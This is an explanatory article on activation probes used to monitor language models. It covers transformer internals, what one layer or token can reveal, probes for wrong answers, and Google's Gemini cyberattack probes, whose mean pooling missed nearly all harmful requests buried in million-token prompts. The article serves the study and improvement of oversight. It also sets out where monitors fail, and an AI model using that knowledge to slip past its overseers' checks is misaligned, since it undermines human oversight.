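# What partial observation of activations can and cannot reveal for model monitoring

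## What an activation monitor reads and what it leaves out

An activation monitor is a classifier that reads some of a language model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes while processing text. It returns a score, such as how likely it is that a user wants help with a weapon or that the model's answer is a lie. AI developers like these monitors because they add little computation, as the model has to compute the activations anyway. They also like them because the text a model writes may not reveal everything that matters about how the model arrived at it.

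An activation monitor usually reads a very small part of a model's activations, taken from one stage of processing and often from a single word or an average over many words. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for much longer, since electrodes record only a few of a brain's cells, and they still disagree about what such recordings can establish. Unlike neuroscientists, researchers studying a language model could in principle record everything. How much a monitor loses by recording less depends on how the model distributes information across its parts.

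Probes are small classifiers trained on a network's internal states. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used it in 2016 as a diagnostic to find out what information a simple classifier could recover from a trained network, and from which parts. Safety researchers later turned probes into monitors that run alongside a model in use.

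### The grid of layers and positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. It passes every vector through a stack of layers. We can picture the computation as a grid, with token positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell holds the vector for one token at one layer. Each layer reads the current vector and adds something to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

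Two components do the adding, and Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the steps. Let $h_p^{(l)}$ be the vector at position $p$ as it enters layer $l$. The first component, attention, consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token a head computes a query, a key and a value, all three by multiplying the (rescaled) vector by fixed matrices. It compares the query at position $p$ with the keys at position $p$ and every earlier position, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The second component, a feedforward network, works on each position separately. In outline:

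$$\hat h_p = h_p^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attention}\big(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_p^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_p^{(l+1)} = \hat h_p + \mathrm{Feedforward}(\hat h_p)$$

Attention is the only place where information moves between columns of the grid, and it moves only from earlier tokens to later ones.

A token's keys and values never change once computed, so the model stores them for every layer in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. When the model generates a new token, its computation starts at the first layer, and at each layer attention reads the entries that earlier tokens left at that same layer. This same-layer access substantially affects what a monitor can conclude.

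A monitor on the residual stream reads the running total of contributions at a given layer and token position. The individual contributions generally can't be recovered from that total, so measuring what one attention head added requires recording that head's output.

### Probes, thresholds and errors

In its simplest form a probe is a weighted sum. It multiplies each number in a vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

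$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

A probe of this kind is linear up to the final squeeze, which does not change the order of the scores. Before that step, each number in $h$ raises or lowers the score by an amount that does not depend on the other numbers. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output, such as medical advice, could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes training examples, recorded the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80, and trained probes on the recordings. They chose the layer by cross-validation with an early version of the probe. Because a conversation has many tokens and a monitor needs one verdict, they also pooled the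 readings, for example by averaging them or by letting the probe learn how to weight the tokens.

A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold and flags every case above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Raising the threshold tends to lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

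AUROC is a convenient measure, but a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most high-stakes conversations when the threshold is set to limit false alarms. The best design of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.95 on their development data. Yet at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes test conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they tried as a classifier caught 55%, though the probes used roughly a millionth of the compute of such classifiers. If one conversation in 10,000 is high-stakes, such a probe would flag 43 of the 100 high-stakes conversations in a million, along with 9,999 of the others. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes with these error rates should not act on users directly, and propose them as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute. That seems right, though much of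 the system's accuracy then depends on the second check.

An AUROC also depends on the cases used to compute it, so a developer can't tell from it alone how often a probe will block other kinds of prompts. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on the contrast that the probes had learned. The same kind of sensor blocked 95.5 to 97.7% of a selected set of successful attacks, but also 59.6 to 68.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a test built around harmless questions that sound dangerous, like "How do I kill a Python process?"

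### How much of the grid a probe reads

Google's Gemma 4 31B gives a useful sense of scale because its weights are public and Sion (2026) recorded its activations at almost every depth in *Before the Choice*, a study of what a model represents just before it answers. Sion recorded one token position per prompt, capturing 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each. There are more vectors than the 60 layers listed in Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, partly because the capture includes the final state twice, before and after a last rescaling step. Recording every position of a 1,000-token transcript (roughly a page and a half of English) in the same way would give the totals below.

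| What the monitor reads | Numbers | Share of the full capture |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, last token | 5,376 | 0.0016% |
| All 62 vectors, last token | 333,312 | 0.1% |
| One vector at each of 1,000 tokens | 5,376,000 | 1.6% |
| All 62 vectors at each of 1,000 tokens | 333,312,000 | 100% |

The full capture covers only the residual stream. Inside each layer, the feedforward network expands the 5,376 numbers to 21,504 before shrinking them again. Over 60 layers, the capture therefore misses another 1.3 million numbers per token.

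*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) gives the dimensions of the model's key-value cache. Fifty of the sixty layers are local. Their attention covers the latest 1,024 tokens, and each stores keys and values for 16 heads of 256 numbers. The other ten are global. Their attention covers the whole text, and each stores keys and values for 4 heads of 512 numbers. A standard cache therefore holds 450,560 numbers per token, more than the residual capture. Only the ten global layers give the current token direct access to text 5,000 tokens back. Local and global layers alternate in a fixed pattern, and Google's *Gemma 4 31B* model card specifies that the last layer is always global.

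Most of these numbers depend on one another, so the 0.0016% is not a share of the information. Each layer adds to the vector below it, so neighbouring layers largely repeat each other, and the model computes all the keys, values and feedforward activations from the residual stream. A small readout set might therefore lose almost nothing. To find out, one has to work out which of the other numbers can be determined from the ones in the set.

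### What one layer determines

The residual stream vectors at layer $l$, at every position so far, determine everything the model computes above that layer at those positions, including the next-token probabilities, because every later step uses only these vectors and the model's fixed weights. Qasim and colleagues prove this by working up through the layers one at a time.

They also tested this by running small models on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", then replacing the second prompt's vectors at one layer with those of the first and letting the computation continue. At each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M and the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the output was "Canberra", with next-token probabilities identical to those of the first prompt. The experiment could hardly have come out differently, but it confirms that the software has no side channel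 that the equations leave out.

If a monitor reads only $h_t^{(l)}$, the vector at the last token, it lacks the keys and values from earlier positions that the token will draw on in the next attention step. Information at position 40 that has had no visible effect on the last token at layer 20 can still reach it at layer 21 and decide the answer. The exception is after the last layer, where there is no more attention and the last token's vector alone determines the probabilities for the next token.

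Even a full layer of activations is not enough to compute the text after that next token. The model processes the new token from the bottom layer up, using the cached keys and values at every layer, including all those below $l$. It computed those lower keys and values from lower residual vectors, which can't be recovered from layer $l$ simply by applying the model's layers.

The limit shows up as an engineering constraint in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorKV*. They save memory by throwing the cache away, keeping the residual stream at a few anchor layers for every token, and rebuilding the missing keys and values by replaying the model upwards from the nearest anchor. In their eight-layer illustration the anchors sit at layers 0 and 4. The anchor at 4 restores the cache for layers 4 to 7, and layers 0 to 3 need the anchor at 0. Without it, replay has nowhere to start from. With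 anchors in the right places the method is exact: across twelve models from six families, the rebuilt keys and values matched the originals bit for bit. (Layers with local attention, as in Gemma, need each token's position number as well.)

Qasim and colleagues write that the residual stream "determines all subsequent computation", which is broader than their result. The claim holds for the residual stream as a whole, or for its lowest level, which is the text in another form. A single layer partway up determines the computation only until the next token. A monitor halfway up Gemma 4 31B could read every position and still lack the keys and values of about thirty layers, which the model will use to compute every future token. Models also usually draw each token at random from the computed probabilities, so the same state can lead to different texts. A monitor that finds nothing at token 1,000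 therefore has to keep checking as the text grows.

### Present, readable and used

The argument so far covers only whether one can carry the computation forward from a given set of vectors. One could also try to recover the text from the vectors and rerun the model from the start. If that worked, even a single vector would determine the entire computation.

In principle, a transformer's last-token vector identifies the prompt that produced it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that random initialisation and ordinary training have probability zero of giving a standard transformer weights for which two different prompts produce the same last-token vector. Their proof assumes smooth components and unrounded arithmetic, so they also searched for collisions in real models, counting two vectors as colliding if they were less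 than one millionth apart. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

Recovering the text is harder than knowing that the vectors contain it. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers it from one layer's vectors at *all* positions. The algorithm starts with the first token, tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, with the small model GPT-2, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. They leave open how to recover the text efficiently from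 the last vector alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise explains that the vectors at all positions admit exactly one correct answer, but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

This forces a distinction between three claims that are easy to run together.

The weakest claim is that information is *present*, meaning that some procedure could extract it, however much computation that took. The injectivity theorem makes this claim almost trivial. The last token's vector identifies the prompt, so it contains the answer to any question that the prompt settles. If the prompt includes a 300-digit number, that covers whether the number is prime, which nobody would expect a probe to report.

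A stronger claim is that a given probe can *read* the information. A comparison of probe designs by McKenzie and colleagues shows the difference. The probe on the last token did consistently poorly, while the probes that took every token into account did best. If the theorem applies to Llama-3.3-70B, and there is little reason to doubt that it does, the last vector identified the entire conversation, but not in a form that a linear probe could pick up. For the same reason, when a probe finds nothing, the result is evidence only about that probe, at that location in the model, with that much training data. Sion states the rule that failed detection does not demonstrate absence, and recommends first checking that the instrument can detect something known to be there.

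Averaging, pooling or otherwise processing a set of measurements can discard information about the thing of interest but cannot add any. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It also applies to the model, whose layers process the text, so no layer contains more information about the prompt than the prompt itself. An ideal reader of the text who also knew the model's weights could therefore match any activation monitor, leaving aside random draws. Real probes are weak, however, and processing can rearrange information into a form they can use. This is why a linear probe's AUROC can rise from one layer to the next even though the information cannot increase, and why monitoring activations is worthwhile.

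The third claim is that the model *uses* the information, meaning that its behaviour would change without it. A good AUROC does not show this, and neither does steering, a common test in which a researcher adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations and checks whether the output changes. *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a large enough push along a merely correlated direction can also move the activations across a decision boundary. It proposes also removing the component of the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the model was relying on that direction, but if it doesn't, the test is inconclusive because other layers can compensate for the loss.

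A monitor doesn't need the third claim to hold for the cases it was tuned on, just as a smoke detector is useful although smoke doesn't cause the fire. But it can fail badly when the correlation breaks. *The Entanglement Wall* tested probes, without retraining them, on harmful and harmless requests with matching wording. Their AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.590 and 0.690 on the full matched set. The most likely explanation is that the probes had mostly learned to detect risky-sounding subject matter, which went along with harm in the training data. There would be more reason to expect a probe to keep working if it read something the model relies on to produce the harmful behaviour, but even that wouldn't guarantee it.

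### A signal in two places

Strictly speaking, then, almost all information about a prompt can be recovered from the last token's vector. Researchers use "distributed" in a more practical sense, for a signal that a workable reader can recover from several places together but not from any one of them. The smallest example of such a signal requires two bits.

Suppose a model records in its notes whether a door is locked, and later tells a user whether it is. Let $a$ be 1 if the notes record the door as locked and 0 if not, and let $b$ be 1 if the reply states that it is locked and 0 if not. The monitor should flag a reply that contradicts the notes, so the label is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they match. Suppose also that all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common. At the bottom of the grid, before any attention, one position holds $a$ and another holds $b$.

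The reply contradicts the notes half the time whether $a$ is 0 or 1, so a probe on the first position does no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. More training data or a better probe design would not improve it, because the information is absent at that position. By symmetry, the same is true of the second position.

Averaging the two positions brings both bits together, and a linear probe still fails. The mean is ½ for every contradiction, and for consistent replies it is 0 or 1 equally often. Any score that rises with the mean ranks a contradiction above half of the consistent replies and below the other half: 0.5 again. Giving each position its own weight doesn't help. With weights $u$ and $v$, the two kinds of contradiction score $u$ and $v$, and the two kinds of consistent reply score 0 and $u + v$. Whatever the weights, the contradictions win exactly half of the four comparisons.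 (A single threshold can do somewhat better than this suggests. Flagging every case where the mean is above ¼ catches all the contradictions and half of the consistent replies, which makes 75% of verdicts correct at an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC and the error rates really are different measures.)

A nonlinear reader of both positions can achieve an AUROC of 1 by using the score $(a-b)^2$, which is 1 for every contradiction and 0 otherwise. The mean of the two bits would also be enough for a reader that checks whether it is close to ½. Taking the maximum is worse. It raises the AUROC to 0.75, but "locked in the notes only" and "locked in both" produce the same number, so by the data-processing inequality no later step can distinguish them.

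A transformer can do the nonlinear step itself. At some layer, attention copies $a$ into the column that holds $b$. The vector there now contains both bits, but a linear probe on it still scores 0.5. Two feedforward units, one active when $a$ exceeds $b$ and the other when $b$ exceeds $a$, then write their sum into the residual stream along a separate direction. From that point on, a linear probe detects the contradiction perfectly, as long as later layers don't change that direction. The same kind of probe would still score 0.5 if it were trained one layer lower or on the position that holds the notes.

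## Detecting wrong answers from a single token

Whether an answer is wrong depends on both the question and the answer. A probe can test for a wrong answer at any token from the end of the question to the end of the response, and the choice of token greatly affects how well it works.

Researchers used to read the last token of the response or the last token of the prompt. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, argued that both choices pass over the tokens that matter most. They studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Their ten datasets covered trivia, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and film-review sentiment, among other tasks. The models answered in free text, always choosing the most probable next token. At every layer and token position, Orgad and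 colleagues trained a linear probe on the feedforward output to predict whether the answer was correct. (In preliminary tests the residual stream and the attention heads did about as well.)

They were interested in the *exact answer tokens*, the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

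### Where the signal is strongest

Orgad and colleagues mapped the AUROC by layer and token and found that it was usually highest in the middle and later layers. The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the response began, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again towards the end of the response, but stayed below its peak. Nearly all the models and datasets showed this pattern.

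The early signal appears before the model has produced an answer. Orgad and colleagues take it to reflect the model's general ability to answer the question. A probe at that point can pick out hard questions, but it must give the same score to two different answers sampled for the same question, because both start from the same vector.

Two later studies match parts of this curve. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) measured only the first five positions and found that in Pythia-1.4B the AUROC fell from 0.663 before the first output token to 0.580 four tokens later. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.630 to 0.601. *DRIFT* (2026) let a detector use all the answer tokens produced so far, and its AUROC rose steadily, by 4.9 points from the first 5% of the answer to the full answer. Such a detector keeps the early signal even when the current token carries little.

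The table gives some of the AUROCs Orgad and colleagues report. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and Winobias tests whether a model can tell which of two people a pronoun refers to when the correct answer goes against gender stereotypes. The last column is their best score without a probe, usually from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens.

| Model and dataset | Probe at end of question | Probe at last token of response | Probe at last exact answer token | Best score without a probe |
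|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B base, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

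Moving from the last token to the answer token raised the AUROC by as much as 0.32, for the base version of Llama on Winobias, but the gain varied by model and dataset. On TriviaQA, it was 0.14 for the tuned Mistral model and 0.01 for the base version. On questions about film roles, the AUROC was slightly higher at the last token for the base versions of both Mistral and Llama.

Probing the answer tokens also requires finding them. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues searched the response for the known correct answer, and if it wasn't there they asked a language model to pick out the answer. A deployed monitor doesn't have the correct answer to search for, but in a trial on TriviaQA the four models extracted the answers from their own responses 95 to 99% of the time. Detectors that read the whole grid don't need to find the answer. Another problem is that the procedure finds right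 answers by string search but uses a model to find wrong ones. If the two methods tend to pick slightly different tokens, a probe could exploit that, and part of the gain would be an artefact. The token just after the answer gave similar results, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

### Poor transfer between datasets

A probe trained on one dataset often did poorly on another. Most of the transfer scores that Orgad and colleagues report are above 0.5, but no score could fall below 0.5 because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for signals that reverse. It is more informative to compare the probes with a simple output score, the lowest logit among the answer tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The transferred probes rarely beat this output score, and did so mostly between tasks that need similar skills,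 such as two sets of factual questions.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. The researchers computed the average direction from wrong to right answers in activation space separately for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. In two of three small models, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. A linear probe aligned with one direction barely detects a signal along a nearly perpendicular one. A monitor trained on trivia may therefore fail on another kind of error even if it reads activations at the right token.

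### Does the last token keep the signal?

A last-token probe works only if the model carries the signal to the end of the text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) counts the assumption that it does among the flawed assumptions behind most truth probes. In "Boston is in the US.", such a probe reads the activation at the full stop. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad would rather read the point where the sentence becomes a claim. That point isn't known in advance, so they want a probe that can find it.

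Part of the evidence comes from running last-token probes on earlier tokens. The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false until its last word. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations up to "in" are identical whether the next word is "Latvia" or "Estonia", and no probe could distinguish the true sentence from the false one using those activations. Yet the probes produced confident classifications on words like "the", "city" and "of".

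Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared probes on 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were neither because they concerned invented things, such as a city called Staakess. Their own probe, sAwMIL, treats a statement as a bag of tokens, only a few of which carry the signal. It first fits a classifier to whole bags, then keeps the highest-scoring tokens from the part where the claim is complete, and trains a final classifier to separate those from all the others. sAwMIL kept its performance when applied to whole sentences. Probes trained on last tokens got worse, and much worse if they had been trained only to separate true from false.

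This is a good reason not to run a last-token probe on every token of a text and act on the highest score, but it is weaker evidence that the last token lacks the signal. A three-class probe trained on last tokens did about as well as sAwMIL when both read only the last token. sAwMIL had an advantage on whole sentences because its training had labelled the earlier tokens as carrying no signal. The statements were also short and ended with the claim, so the model had to carry little information forward to the last token. The free-text responses in the table are a better test of whether the signal reaches the last token. For the two tuned models in the table, the last token scored between 0.02 and 0.18 below the answer token. Some of the signal usually reaches the end in a form that a linear probe can read, and how much depends on the model and the task.

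### Two routes to the answer token

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) traced the source of the signal at the answer token in 12 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. They reran each model while blocking attention from all later tokens to the key words of the question. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?" these are "capital" and "South Carolina". The block covered every layer up to the one that a trained probe read. They called a case question-anchored if the block flipped the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored otherwise.

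Sorting cases by whether the verdict flips will always produce one group that reacts strongly and one that doesn't, so the split alone is weak evidence, but other tests support the distinction. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect. When Luo and colleagues swapped the subject of a correctly answered question for another question's subject, the probe changed its verdict much more often in question-anchored cases. When they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone, verdicts in answer-anchored cases barely changed.

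The question-anchored route resembles the locked-door example after attention has copied the notes into the reply's column. Models were more accurate when they used this route, and these cases tended to involve better-known people and things. Luo and colleagues conclude that models use it when they have the relevant knowledge and otherwise rely on patterns in their own answer.

It is less clear what information the probe uses on the answer-anchored route. Free-text answers often repeat the question ("The capital of South Carolina is..."), so deleting the question may not delete its content. The probe might also have learned that certain kinds of answer tend to be wrong. Luo and colleagues found the same split when they read the final token, the last answer token, and the token just before the answer. The model hasn't produced the answer yet at the token before it, so the answer's content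 can't explain the probe's prediction there.

The distinction still helps detect wrong answers. A classifier on the unmodified activations predicted the route with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models for which Luo and colleagues tabulate it. They used these predictions to strengthen or weaken attention from the answer to the question before reading the probe. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the probe's AUROC from 0.776 to 0.831 on TriviaQA, and from 0.702 to 0.791 on questions that people had typed into Google.

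### Last token or average

For some signals, it hardly matters whether a probe reads one token or averages over all of them. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps in which an earlier step already contained a wrong result. They trained probes to detect the corrupted context from activations, either at the last prompt token or averaged over all prompt tokens. Across five set-ups (four models, one of them also run with extended reasoning), the best layer scored 0.985 to 0.994 with the last token and 0.980 to 0.997 with the mean. The two scores never differed by more than 0.005 within a set-up.

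Before the first layer, the last token had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, while the mean over tokens already scored about 0.91. The model hasn't processed anything at that point, and the mean depends only on which tokens the prompt contains, so odd numbers and units must give away many of the errors. Goel and colleagues instead attribute the 0.91 to tokens that come after the model has processed the corruption. After one layer, attention had brought much of this information to the last token, whose AUROC rose by about 0.4. A probe trained on four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case, so the probes were not simply memorising particular kinds of error.

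The same probes could not predict whether the corruption would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53 among corrupted problems. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying. However, these probes were trained to detect corruption, and a probe trained on the failures themselves might do better. The models also solved only 23 to 31% of the *clean* problems, which left few correct answers to spoil. Even so, a monitor can detect that something in the context is wrong with an AUROC of 0.99 and still be unable to predict a wrong answer.

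### Do activations add anything to the output?

Orgad and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that a model may encode the correct answer internally and still give a wrong one. They sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. Accuracy rose, with gains of 30 to 40 points in some categories of question where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. They compared the probe with the model's default answer, a random choice and a majority vote, but not with choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Without that comparison, the results don't show that the knowledge is hidden, because the output probabilities might contain it too.

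In the table, the probe is much better than the model's output at detecting wrong answers on Winobias. On TriviaQA with the base Mistral model, the lowest probability among the answer tokens does as well as the probe.

Armstrong and colleagues also argue that activations contain more information about correctness than the output reflects. They estimated a direction from 50 labelled questions and used it to choose among multiple-choice answers. Its choices were more accurate than those based on the model's log-probabilities, by up to 32 percentage points on factual benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. The comparison favoured the direction, because only it was fitted to labelled examples. The larger gap on TruthfulQA is plausible because the benchmark tests misconceptions, and a common falsehood can easily be more probable text than the truth. But the direction might also reflect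 how the benchmark's true answers tend to be worded.

Recent comparisons with stronger baselines mostly find small gains from using activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states (another name for these activations) to a detector that already used the output. The AUROC rose by 0.0016 and 0.0040 on a task where the model had to name identifiers that exist in a database, and by 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions. On the identifier task, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for one model. A probe at the answer token can also read which answer the model gave, so it may score well by learning only which answers are usually wrong.

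*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe reached 0.818. The models in that test often failed by writing fragments, which were easy to see in the text.

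Two other studies give the claim of hidden knowledge some support. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model on hidden states, trained with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answer, especially the less common statistics. It did not compare these estimates with the full output probabilities. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on choosing among 30 answers. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. The claim of hidden knowledge is therefore weaker than it looked in 2024 but remains open, and testing it properly means correcting probes for the model's output confidence.

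The dispute over whether activations add information beyond the output doesn't affect the finding about position. Armstrong and colleagues always read the last token of a text that ended with the candidate answer, so their results can't show whether another token would have been better or worse. Position also matters for a monitor that doesn't use activations. For the tuned Mistral model, Orgad and colleagues compared the lowest logit over the whole response with the lowest logit over the answer tokens alone. Using only the answer tokens raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.71 on arithmetic, but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.53 on Winobias. Finding the answer first would therefore usually help even if the activations contained nothing that the output lacked. A probe at the end of the question can also flag a likely error before the model has written anything, which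 output scores cannot do. *Detection Without Correction* gives this as the main reason to keep using probes.

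## Google's probes on prompts of a million tokens

A monitor that reads every token still has to combine its readings into one verdict, and that step can lose a clear signal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes this problem in probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The probes read the residual stream at one layer, halfway through the model, for every token of the prompt but not for the model's reply.

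The monitor processes every token in the prompt, including those of any harmful request. Whether it flags the request depends largely on how it pools information across tokens.

### Five pooling rules

Every rule below starts from a score $v_j$ for each token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. A linear probe computes this score directly from the token's vector, while the other probes first pass the vector through a small neural network. Attention pooling and the rolling window also use a second learned number, $q_j$, which sets how much weight the token gets.

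| Pooling rule | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$ |
| Exponential moving average | $\max_j m_j$, where $m_j = \alpha v_j + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}$ and $m_0 = 0$ |
| Attention | $\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_j} v_j \,\big/\, \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_j}$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j v_j$ |
| Rolling window of $w$ tokens | $\max_t \Big( \sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_j} v_j \,\big/\, \sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_j} \Big)$ |

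Most of these rules are older than the Gemini work. The moving average comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of probes that detect bioweapons requests. They noticed that mean probes did worse on long inputs, where the dangerous content may be a tiny fraction of the text, so they trained a mean probe as usual and switched to the moving average only when using it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest token supplies half of the average, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Kramár and colleagues credit attention pooling to Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025). McKenzie and colleagues introduced the rolling window for probes, using 40 tokens with equal weights. The Gemini version uses ten tokens and adds the attention weights.

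The probes with a neural network usually have several heads, each of which scores tokens in its own way. The maximum probe, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, adds up the highest score from each head.

### Trained on short prompts, tested on long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. For each design, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They set the threshold on the same data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

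To make long test prompts, Google's researchers had Gemini reproduce public code repositories related to a request and filled the prompt almost to its limit. In the attacks, the harmful request appeared at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts contained ordinary coding questions and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
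|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
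| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The last two rows are language models that read the prompt as text and classify it.

The mean and attention probes work reasonably well on short attacks but are almost useless on long ones. Comparing the two linear probes shows that pooling causes the failure. Both learned their weights from mean-pooled short prompts, and they differ only in how they combine the token scores at test time. The mean probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks, while the moving-average probe missed 1.73% but flagged far more harmless prompts. The signal was therefore still present in the individual tokens. Attention probes behaved similarly. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the pooling of a trained attention probe with a maximum, the probe missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the harmless long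 prompts.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests there were 231 test prompts, although the paper's appendix lists larger numbers. If 231 is correct, the rolling-window probe missed seven attacks, and its true miss rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6%.

### Why averaging loses the request

Suppose a harmful request takes up 200 tokens, and each of them scores higher than an ordinary token by an amount $d$. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request raises the mean by a fifth of $d$. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it raises the mean by

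$$\frac{200}{900{,}000}\,d \approx 0.00022\,d,$$

or 0.022% of the effect on each token. A threshold that suits short prompts will almost never detect such a small change.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. If the scores of ordinary tokens vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of 900,000 of them has a standard deviation of about $0.001\sigma$. The request's tokens would have to score nearly $5\sigma$ above the rest to move the mean by one of its own standard deviations. In real code the problem is probably worse, because whole repositories can score higher or lower than others. In a window of ten request tokens, the same $5\sigma$ difference would move the average by about 15 of its own standard deviations.

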